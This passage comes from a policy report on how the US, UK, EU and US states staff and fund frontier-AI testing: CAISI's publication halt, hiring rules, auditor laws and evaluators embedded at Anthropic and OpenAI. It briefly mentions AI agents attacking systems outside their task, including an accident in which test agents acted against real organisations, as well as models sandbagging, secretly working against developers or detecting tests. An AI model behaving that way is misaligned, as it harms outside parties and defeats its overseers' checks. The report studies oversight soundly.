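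Transformer describes a struggle for influence in which CAISI was a minor participant. The main participants included David Sacks, formerly the president's AI czar, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials afterwards, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer also found that CAISI had a peripheral role in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

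If CAISI tested the model a few days before the restriction, its results could still have alarmed someone senior and contributed to the decision. Transformer thinks they had little influence, and its account of who argued with whom supports that. CAISI has not published the tests, so nobody outside the government can tell whether they mattered or whether the restriction was technically sound.

### The order to stop publishing

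By then officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. The month before, it had taken down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. The Commerce Department gave no public explanation, but the newspaper's sources said the White House had ordered the removal while it completed the executive order.

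Some secrecy is defensible. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that a civilian office may not. But a blanket halt also stops publication of low-risk findings, such as whether a developer's safeguards improved. Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

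OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its role and get more resources. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, though its support does not prove that CAISI is lenient. Analysts told the newspaper that companies might have to change their release plans if they feared that security officials would slow them down. Sacks warned that overzealous testing by any agency could hold back innovation.

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe ones. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* says that Congress started asking about the halt in August, so Budd's letter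 came first. It did not oblige the White House to explain the order.

### Why CAISI still published a report on a Chinese model

On 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter, CAISI (2026) released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July. GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The halt reported in June was therefore either temporary or incomplete.

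The administration most likely made an exception for Chinese models. Later in July, UK AISI published a preliminary joint assessment with CAISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. It found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading American closed models in cyber capability. Both publications suited an administration that wanted to show an American lead, and neither revealed anything about an American company's unreleased model. Budd had made a similar argument for publication, though there is no evidence that his letter caused the exception.

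In late November, GLM-5.2 was still the only item under news on CAISI's page, and the Associated Press was still reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Neither fits well with a halt that ended in July, although the White House may have lifted the halt then and later reimposed it, or CAISI may have had nothing else ready.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. It judged the model equal to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability, which makes the cyber gap about four months. UK AISI separately estimated that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind in cyber. The agreement makes both estimates more credible, although the two institutes work together and may share some methods.

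CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. But the model seemed more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. A buyer would want the same kind of report on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, but CAISI hasn't published one for either model.

### Two views of the link to the White House

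The plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, reported in October, made an existing arrangement more formal. According to Reuters, the news website The Information reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

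The halt on publication is the best evidence for critics who fear for CAISI's independence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration was sacrificing consumer protection, privacy and civil rights by treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. If CAISI found a serious fault in an American model, the people who ordered the halt could suppress the finding.

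The events of June give some support to the hope that closeness will bring CAISI more influence. CAISI was in the Commerce Department at the time and had little say in a decision made largely by people around the president. The White House's complaint about poor coordination with the department is at least consistent with that.

CAISI was never fully independent. NIST says CAISI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An office with that job could find it awkward to publish results that foreign regulators would use. More money, or a published assessment of an American model, would support the optimists' view. By the end of November, CAISI had published no such assessment, and the larger budget the White House had requested was not yet law.

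### Looking for a decision that changed in Britain

UK AISI appears to have more influence over its government than CAISI has over the US government. According to Transformer, UK AISI contributes to the work of regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser.

Even so, it is hard to find a government decision that changed because of a UK AISI result. None appears in the institute's list of publications from February 2024 to October 2026. After the Mythos tests, the institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs, and directed them to an existing government scheme. This was sensible, but the government would probably have said much the same without the tests. In October the government promised the institute more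 money, which may reflect confidence in its work but does not show what ministers did with any particular finding.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that UK AISI has no effect on policy. Leung could have told the prime minister about a result in private, and ministers rarely publish such advice. The institute also has no regulatory powers and cannot stop a release, so it is unclear what decision a result could have changed.

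UK AISI's influence on developers is a little easier to see. OpenAI cites the institute's results when discussing the danger of Astra working without written reasoning, and says in the same passage that it has no plans to offer that mode to customers. But OpenAI had its own evidence supporting the same conclusion, and does not say that UK AISI's results changed its mind. The clearest change to follow a UK AISI finding in 2026 was to the institute's own practice. After the accident in its tests, it strengthened the security of its evaluations and published an account of the changes on 1 October.

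Neither the US nor the UK has a rule that connects test results to decisions. The Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models without saying what CAISI had found, and OpenAI could release Astra before UK AISI had finished its tests. More testers might have produced better evidence in both cases, but nobody would have had to wait for it or respond to it.

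## Hiring and keeping experts inside government

Requiring officials to wait for test results would achieve little if the government had too few people to run the tests. US agencies have several ways to hire AI specialists faster, pay them more or borrow them for a limited time. These methods are better at speeding up recruitment than at competing with developers' pay or keeping people for long.

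### Hiring powers and pay

Federal agencies normally have to rank job candidates by set procedures, but direct-hire authority lets them skip most of these for jobs that are hard to fill. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) approved direct hire for technical AI jobs until 2028. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for a think tank allied with President Trump, point out that direct hire makes it easier to select candidates, but attracting them is harder.

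Pay is one reason the US government struggles to hire and keep technical experts. The general federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. An agency could add a 25 per cent bonus, bringing the total to $244,000. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) could approve a 50 per cent bonus, but a separate cap limited total pay to $250,600, so someone at the top of the scale could get only $6,600 more than the agency could offer on its own. OPM can also lift the cap for particular jobs by declaring them critical.

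The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a stronger hiring power. NIST can appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" without following the usual hiring and pay rules, and can pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, which was $289,400 in 2025. The 15 posts are for all of NIST, which also works on subjects such as semiconductors and quantum computing. The power expires in August 2027.

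Three bills would change this. Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would extend the power by two years. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would double the number of experts to 30 and extend the power to the end of 2035. Representative Jay Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give CAISI up to 15 such posts of its own. Its original text appears to contain a drafting error, because the limit of 15 applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also covers CAISI's ordinary staff. Read literally, the bill would shrink CAISI. The committee later made technical changes that may have fixed this.

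A salary of $289,400 is still far below what developers pay, but it is about 50% more than UK AISI's top salary. UK AISI's top salary is almost equal to the top of the general US scale, yet UK AISI has hired far more people than CAISI. American engineers have better-paid alternatives close to home, so the same salary is less competitive in Washington than in London. Still, federal pay limits alone cannot explain why CAISI is so much smaller, because it has never had the money for that many posts at any salary.

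Conflict-of-interest rules can cost a recruit more than the drop in salary. Federal employees generally cannot work on matters that affect a company whose shares they own, so someone coming from a developer may have to sell most of their shares. Relaxing the rule would help with recruitment, but it would also let employees who test a company's models profit from a favourable result. The government could instead let recruits defer the tax on such sales, as it already can for some officials who have to sell.

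### The federal hiring drive and the 2025 cuts

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI began a recruitment drive that the White House called the AI talent surge. The White House promised to hire 100 AI professionals by summer 2024, and reported more than 200 hires in a fact sheet on 26 July 2024. But the government also wanted recruits who could buy and use AI systems, so the total does not show how many could assess a frontier model.

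Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The following month, agencies began dismissing probationary employees, who have usually been in their jobs for less than a year or two and have few rights of appeal. Agencies later told a federal court that they had dismissed about 25,000, although court orders temporarily reinstated many of them. The dismissals hit recent recruits hardest, whatever their skills. According to OPM's director, Scott Kupor, about 317,000 people left federal employment in 2025 and 68,000 joined. Those figures cover every occupation and do not measure how many of the 200 AI hires stayed.

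Congress then tried to limit further cuts. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* describes a provision in the fiscal 2026 spending package that barred agencies from cutting more than 5 per cent of a programme's staff without congressional approval. This offers some protection against mass dismissals, but it does not stop people from resigning because they no longer consider a government job secure.

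### Fellowships and tours of duty

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced its own recruitment programme, the US Tech Force. It hires technologists in cohorts of 1,000 for one or two years and places teams of 30 to 40 in most large agencies. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. Salvador and colleagues call this a success, though expressing interest does not commit anyone to taking a job. The first one-year terms end in December 2026 at the earliest, so it is too early to know how many recruits will stay.

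Agencies pay the fellows from their own budgets. Salvador and colleagues want Congress to provide $50 million to cover a third of each salary. For a cohort of 1,000, this implies average pay of about $150,000.

Short terms suit a field that changes quickly, because each new cohort brings recent knowledge. But a fellow who needs six months to learn how an agency works and obtain a security clearance loses half of a one-year term, or a quarter of a two-year term. An institute staffed entirely by two-year fellows would also lose about half its staff every year, so it would need some permanent employees to maintain its tests and remember which of a developer's past assurances had proved wrong.

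The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, and the home institution can share the cost. The Act does not cover private companies, where most frontier AI specialists work. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for company staff, which Salvador and colleagues propose extending to AI jobs across the government. They also propose a reserve of technologists who would work for the government up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. That might work for improving an agency's software, but it would be a poor way to staff CAISI, because someone still on a developer's payroll should not be testing that developer's models or those of its competitors.

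Legislatures also use fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. A committee can get a fellow able to criticise a system card within weeks, far sooner than Congress could revive OTA. An outside organisation usually pays the fellow, so the member gets this help free.

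Under that arrangement, it matters who the outside organisation is. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was financing AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A member of Congress relying on a fellow's advice would want to know about those ties, even though they do not show that any fellow favoured either company. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which industry and philanthropies could pay for NIST's fellowship programmes. Companies could end up financing the people who examine their models unless the foundation refused developers' money for testing posts.

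Young and Cantwell's bill would address part of this problem. Each year an agency's inspector general would report how many fellows and contractors the agency used to carry out the Act, what they did and who paid them. Fellows would also have to certify that they would not perform "inherently governmental functions", work that only public employees may do. A fellow could probably help run a test, but an official would have to make any decision based on it, and that official would need to understand the result. These reports would not have to include the number of fellows who later took permanent government jobs, which Congress would need to judge whether fellowships build lasting expertise.

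### Supervision as a way to learn

Staff can also gain expertise on the job if the law gives them regular contact with developers. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that governments oversee AI companies much as they oversee banks. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at every level and examine new products before launch. They can respond with anything from informal advice to an order to change a practice.

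Under Wills's scheme, the law would require developers to accept supervision before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

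This would give a regulator knowledge it could not get from occasional document requests. A supervisor with access to OpenAI's security records could have learned of the Medicare breach by 12 August, 29 days before Services Australia did. Supervisors could also see how developers use unreleased models internally.

Some evidence suggests that attention from supervisors changes what companies do. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that rank lower in another district. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had less volatile results, without growing more slowly or earning less. The study did not test how much the supervisors learned.

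Wills concedes that supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they oversee, especially when those companies can offer much higher salaries. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its bank supervision. His 2009 report found that supervisors had deferred too much to banks and that staff were reluctant to speak up. The German supervisors who approved banks' risk models also had expertise and close access, but they still missed a bias worth billions of euros in capital.

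Moving supervisors between developers every few years would make it harder for them to grow too close to one company and let them compare companies' practices. But supervisors would have to start learning again with each move. Wills also acknowledges that supervisors might use their discretion arbitrarily, expand their role beyond the most serious risks or become targets for hackers seeking developers' secrets. The hacking risk is particularly serious when those secrets include the means to copy a model.

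### Regulators who later join industry

The salary gap that worries Wills might lead supervisors to go easy on a company that could hire them, or to work harder to show how good they are.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied US patent examiners, many of whom later join law firms that file patent applications. It compared each examiner's decisions on applications from the firm that later hired them with their decisions on other applications, and found that examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, which suggests that the prospect of a job influenced them even when no offer followed. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, a sign that they were of lower quality.

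*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. It followed the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Its measures of toughness included whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant and whether criminal proceedings followed. On average, lawyers who went on to private law firms had obtained tougher outcomes than those who did not. However, the study found signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

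Neither study could assign future jobs at random, so abler lawyers may simply have won both better results and better jobs. The difference may arise because litigation lets lawyers display their skill in public, while few people notice whether an examiner was right to grant one patent among thousands. AI testing includes both kinds of work. Breaking a model's safeguards shows a skill that developers will pay for, so the hope of a job may encourage tough testing. Judging whether a model has crossed a vague capability threshold is more like granting a patent. A tester could give the developer the benefit of the doubt without anyone noticing, especially if the institute did not publish its assessments.

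Banning staff from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave government would reduce the temptation to favour a future employer. It would also discourage specialists who plan to return to industry after a short period in government. Requiring at least two people to sign off on each threshold judgement would deter fewer recruits, but the safeguard would be weaker if both hoped to work for the same company.

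### The bills to give CAISI a legal basis

CAISI exists because successive administrations chose to keep it, and no statute requires future ones to keep it. Obernolte's bill would establish it in law, within NIST, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 appropriation.

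Obernolte himself thinks this is far too little. He told a hearing in July that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported. The House Science Committee lists his amendment to raise the figure to $100 million as withdrawn. He explained that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wants more than $20 million but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

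As introduced, the bill would fix some of CAISI's recent problems. The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months. The White House would have to include the director in interagency discussions of AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. CAISI had little say when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, and these provisions would at least have included it in the discussions.

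The bill would do less for CAISI's independence. It would let the director decide whether to publish an evaluation, but the secretary, who answers to the president, appoints the director. CAISI would need a developer's consent to release information that developer provided. Testing agreements would stay voluntary, CAISI would have no power to make or enforce rules, and no US government body could use what a developer told CAISI to regulate the related activity. The last provision might persuade developers to share more, but it would also prevent the supervision Wills proposes, which depends on public staff being able to act on what they learn.

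Lieu's bill would authorize only $10 million, and only for fiscal 2027. All three bills would write CAISI into law without giving it new enforcement powers. Obernolte's bill would expire five years after enactment, so a scientist considering a permanent move to government would still have reason to worry about job security.

None of the bills was law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that the House had not voted on Obernolte's package. Obernolte said then that Congress might combine the package's parts into one bill for a December vote. Any bills not enacted will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lofgren's comments suggest that a new bill could then authorize more money.

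Authorization only permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, and Congress sets CAISI's actual funding in a separate appropriation. The White House has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, more than the $20 million in the House bill. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of the spending bill that covers the Commerce Department.

### What each budget would buy

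The table uses IFP's cost model to estimate roughly what these sums would pay for. The model starts with about $350,000 per employee and adds 10 per cent for other overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of that subtotal for contractors and grants and another 8 per cent of it for computing, which brings the total to about $454,000 per employee. The table assumes one support worker for every eight technical staff, the middle of IFP's range. The last column divides the computing budget by roughly $1 million, the estimated cost of repeating OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

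| Annual budget | All staff | Technical staff | Computing | Repeats of OpenAI's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (fiscal 2026 appropriation) | 22 | 20 | $0.7 million | 0.7 |
| $20 million (House bill) | 44 | 39 | $1.4 million | 1.3 |
| $27 million (White House request) | 59 | 53 | $1.8 million | 1.8 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | 220 | 196 | $6.8 million | 6.6 |

With $20 million, CAISI could employ a useful team but could hardly afford to run large tests. Running one test a month on the scale of OpenAI's comparison would cost about $12.3 million a year in computing, and the rest would pay for only 18 people, including support staff. With $100 million, CAISI could run the same tests and still employ about 207 people. Cheaper tests or free computing from developers would ease the problem, although free computing would make CAISI more dependent on the companies it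 tests.

Supervision would also take much of a small budget. Four supervisors at each of five developers would make 20 people, about half the technical staff that $20 million would support. Paying 15 experts the maximum salary instead of IFP's assumed $195,200 would add $1.4 million in pay alone, as much as the computing budget in the table.

IFP, which wants a bigger CAISI, estimates that doing everything the White House has assigned to CAISI would cost at least $84 million a year. Even that may be too low, because IFP assumes that many tests will last for years before they need major updates, which would free the engineers who built them for other work. But UK AISI's expert-level hacking challenges went from impossible for any model to mostly solvable in about a year. If other tests become too easy as quickly, CAISI will have to keep paying people to build new ones.

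## Using outside experts: panels, contractors and auditors

A public body that cannot hire enough specialists can rely on people who work elsewhere. In 2026, the four main ways to do this for frontier AI were expert panels, paid contractors, auditors working under state law, and outside evaluators based inside a developer. These arrangements differ mostly in who controls the expert. A dash in the table means there is no confirmed answer.

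| | Selects the expert | Pays | Grants access | Sees the result | What officials must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Commission | Presumably the Commission | Commission, which can demand records | AI Office | Whether a warning justifies an investigation |
| EU contractors | Commission | Commission | Commission, which can demand the model | Commission | What to test, and whether the contractor tested it well |
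| California auditors | Audited company | Usually the audited company | Audited company | Audited company | Which auditors are competent |
| Illinois auditors | Developer | Developer | Developer, as the law requires | Developer in full, state and public with redactions | Whether the developer's own safety rules are good enough |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | – | Developer | Developer, and the public in part | What the evaluators could not see |

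### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) reserved at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU and closely associated countries, and allowed no more than three people from any one country.

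Ten members come from further afield, including Miles Brundage, an American who once worked on policy at OpenAI. The AI Office employs only EU citizens, so it probably could not have hired most of the ten as staff.

Most members work at universities, and the rest, according to the European Commission, work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society. By contrast, Von Knebel notes that an earlier EU expert group on AI had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and that one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". Von Knebel adds that the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

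The new panel still has some links to developers. Panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which OpenAI chose in November as one of its outside evaluators. He knows frontier testing first-hand, but he may learn things through Apollo that he is not free to tell the Commission. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least see such links.

The panel's main power is to issue a qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can warn the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the highest-risk class. The Commission may then investigate, but it does not have to.

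The panel does not appear to have used this power. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about AI models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no alert. A day later, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents and about monitoring. The panel may have helped frame those questions, though there is no direct evidence of this.

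If an alert does arrive, the AI Office will have to decide whether to assign scarce staff to it. The evidence may conflict, and panel members may disagree with each other.

### Evaluations that the AI Office buys

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. This gives the Commission more control than a public body has under any of the other arrangements, because it chooses and pays the experts, receives the results and can use its legal powers to get them access to the model.

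In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided among risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. That would pay for about ten repeats of OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving no money for staff.

Contractors can build and run tests for the European AI Office, but the office remains responsible for both. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists developing evaluation tools, methods and benchmarks among the office's tasks. If a contractor proposes the tests it already knows how to run, someone at the office has to notice which dangers those tests leave out.

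### Auditors under California and Illinois law

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to have their models audited. Under one of them, SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The framework is voluntary. The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, says it takes effect on 1 January, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation.

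The final text of California's SB 813 does not create a state commission on AI safety. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces that text, but its summary misleadingly describes such a commission. The commission appeared in an earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed.

A company may pay the organization that assesses it, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each designated organization must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, but it does not have to tell them what its audits found. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive, so developers have some reason to buy one.

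California's AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before they sell or carry out an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) does not require them to pass a test of competence. An auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedures. A state agency publishes these with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and neither has to send the state a copy.

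Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the law's rules on independence and report content. Those standards may ensure honest bookkeeping, but they will not help an accountant recognise when a model is sandbagging.

People auditing a company cannot negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier draft, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that rule. The agency estimated that the draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

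The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents argued that the state was regulating AI audits before there were agreed standards or enough qualified auditors. They had an interest in avoiding audits, but qualified auditors are scarce. The same few organisations, such as METR and Apollo, keep appearing in accounts of frontier testing.

Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The state does not license the auditors, but they must have experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. Scott Wisor of the Secure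 AI Project, which supported the bill, says in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that developers could use the Big Four accounting firms.

The developer must show its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. It may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for further access, but the developer can still remove trade secrets and sensitive security information.

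The audit mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. When Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons, an auditor under this law could have checked whether the company had published a reason for the change, but would not have had to decide whether the new threshold was too lenient. The developer also chooses and pays its own auditor, as in Gujarat before the auditor trial. The Act's audit provisions include no random re-checks and no limit on how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

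A draft federal bill would give more of this work to government. Transformer reports that under the bill, CAISI would license and oversee the outside auditors. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have also offered outsiders access without any law requiring it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

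Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and legal advice, and that METR can say publicly if it thinks a cut is excessive. METR does not normally see the models' architecture, because evaluators may also work with other companies.

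Only METR has these terms so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, has the lowest level and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. An official who reads a reassuring SecureBio report about an Anthropic model should therefore ask whether a less reassuring one went unpublished.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for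 behaviour such as deception. Its pilot lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than those Anthropic gave METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or commercial reasons, and chooses which employees Apollo can talk to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the account relies largely on the evaluators' announcements. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

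NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

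These restrictions would matter most in a case like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's security team knew about for at least four weeks before the company told Australia. An employee worried about the delay could not have discussed it freely with an evaluator bound by Apollo's terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

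Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company could not revoke. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. The terms that Anthropic published a month after Gyges wrote answer part of the criticism by giving METR a right to publish, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement. Doing so would embarrass the company, whereas a bank has no power to dismiss its public supervisors.

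### The case for outsiders

Outside experts can start sooner than new officials. METR was inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's promise, while a candidate for the EU AI Office may wait many months to start. But formal selection can be slow for outsiders too. The Commission took about a year to form its panel after calling for members.

Contractors and nonprofits also set their own salaries, so they can hire people who would turn down government pay. If the government is the customer, it still pays those salaries through the contractor's fee.

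The shortage of talent is a better argument for using outside experts, because one good team can serve several governments and compare several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning. Few public bodies could have gathered that evidence themselves.

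But outsiders can be short of time and people too. The researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' findings often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. Von Knebel also worries that borrowing expertise without building any in-house can make a regulator more dependent over time.

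### What officials still need to know

An official who buys an evaluation has to specify it. Suppose the AI Office wants to know how often an agent attacks systems outside its task. If a contractor runs the agent 100 times and sees no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 runs with no attacks. If each run used 100 million tokens, the cap UK AISI set when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a run would cost about $1,000 at GPT-6 Astra's launch price for input tokens. The smaller test would then cost about $100,000 and the larger one about $3 million.

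The contractor can do this arithmetic, but the office has to decide what rate is low enough and whether the answer is worth the money. The contract must also specify which safeguards to switch off, what the agent may do on the internet, and what to do if the model appears to detect that it is being tested. Even specialists can leave gaps in such instructions, as shown by an accident at UK AISI in which agents acted against real organisations.

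An agency that licenses auditors must be able to tell thorough ones from careless ones. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, a thorough auditor finds 80 per cent of such faults, a careless one finds 20 per cent, and neither raises false alarms. A clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent if the auditor is thorough, but only to about 17 per cent if the auditor is careless. An agency that cannot tell the two apart does not know which figure applies, and a developer that can has a reason to hire the careless one.

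An agency could test auditors by planting known faults in a model and seeing who finds them, but it would need someone who could design convincing faults. California's agency must instead consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the subject, but their employers share an interest in lenient auditors.

Officials also need technical knowledge to interpret the finished audit report. If an Illinois official reads that a developer "substantially complied" with its framework, the official would need to check whether the auditor tested anything or only read documents, and judge whether the framework covered the right dangers. The Act requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, but this helps only if the reader can tell when a missing passage matters.

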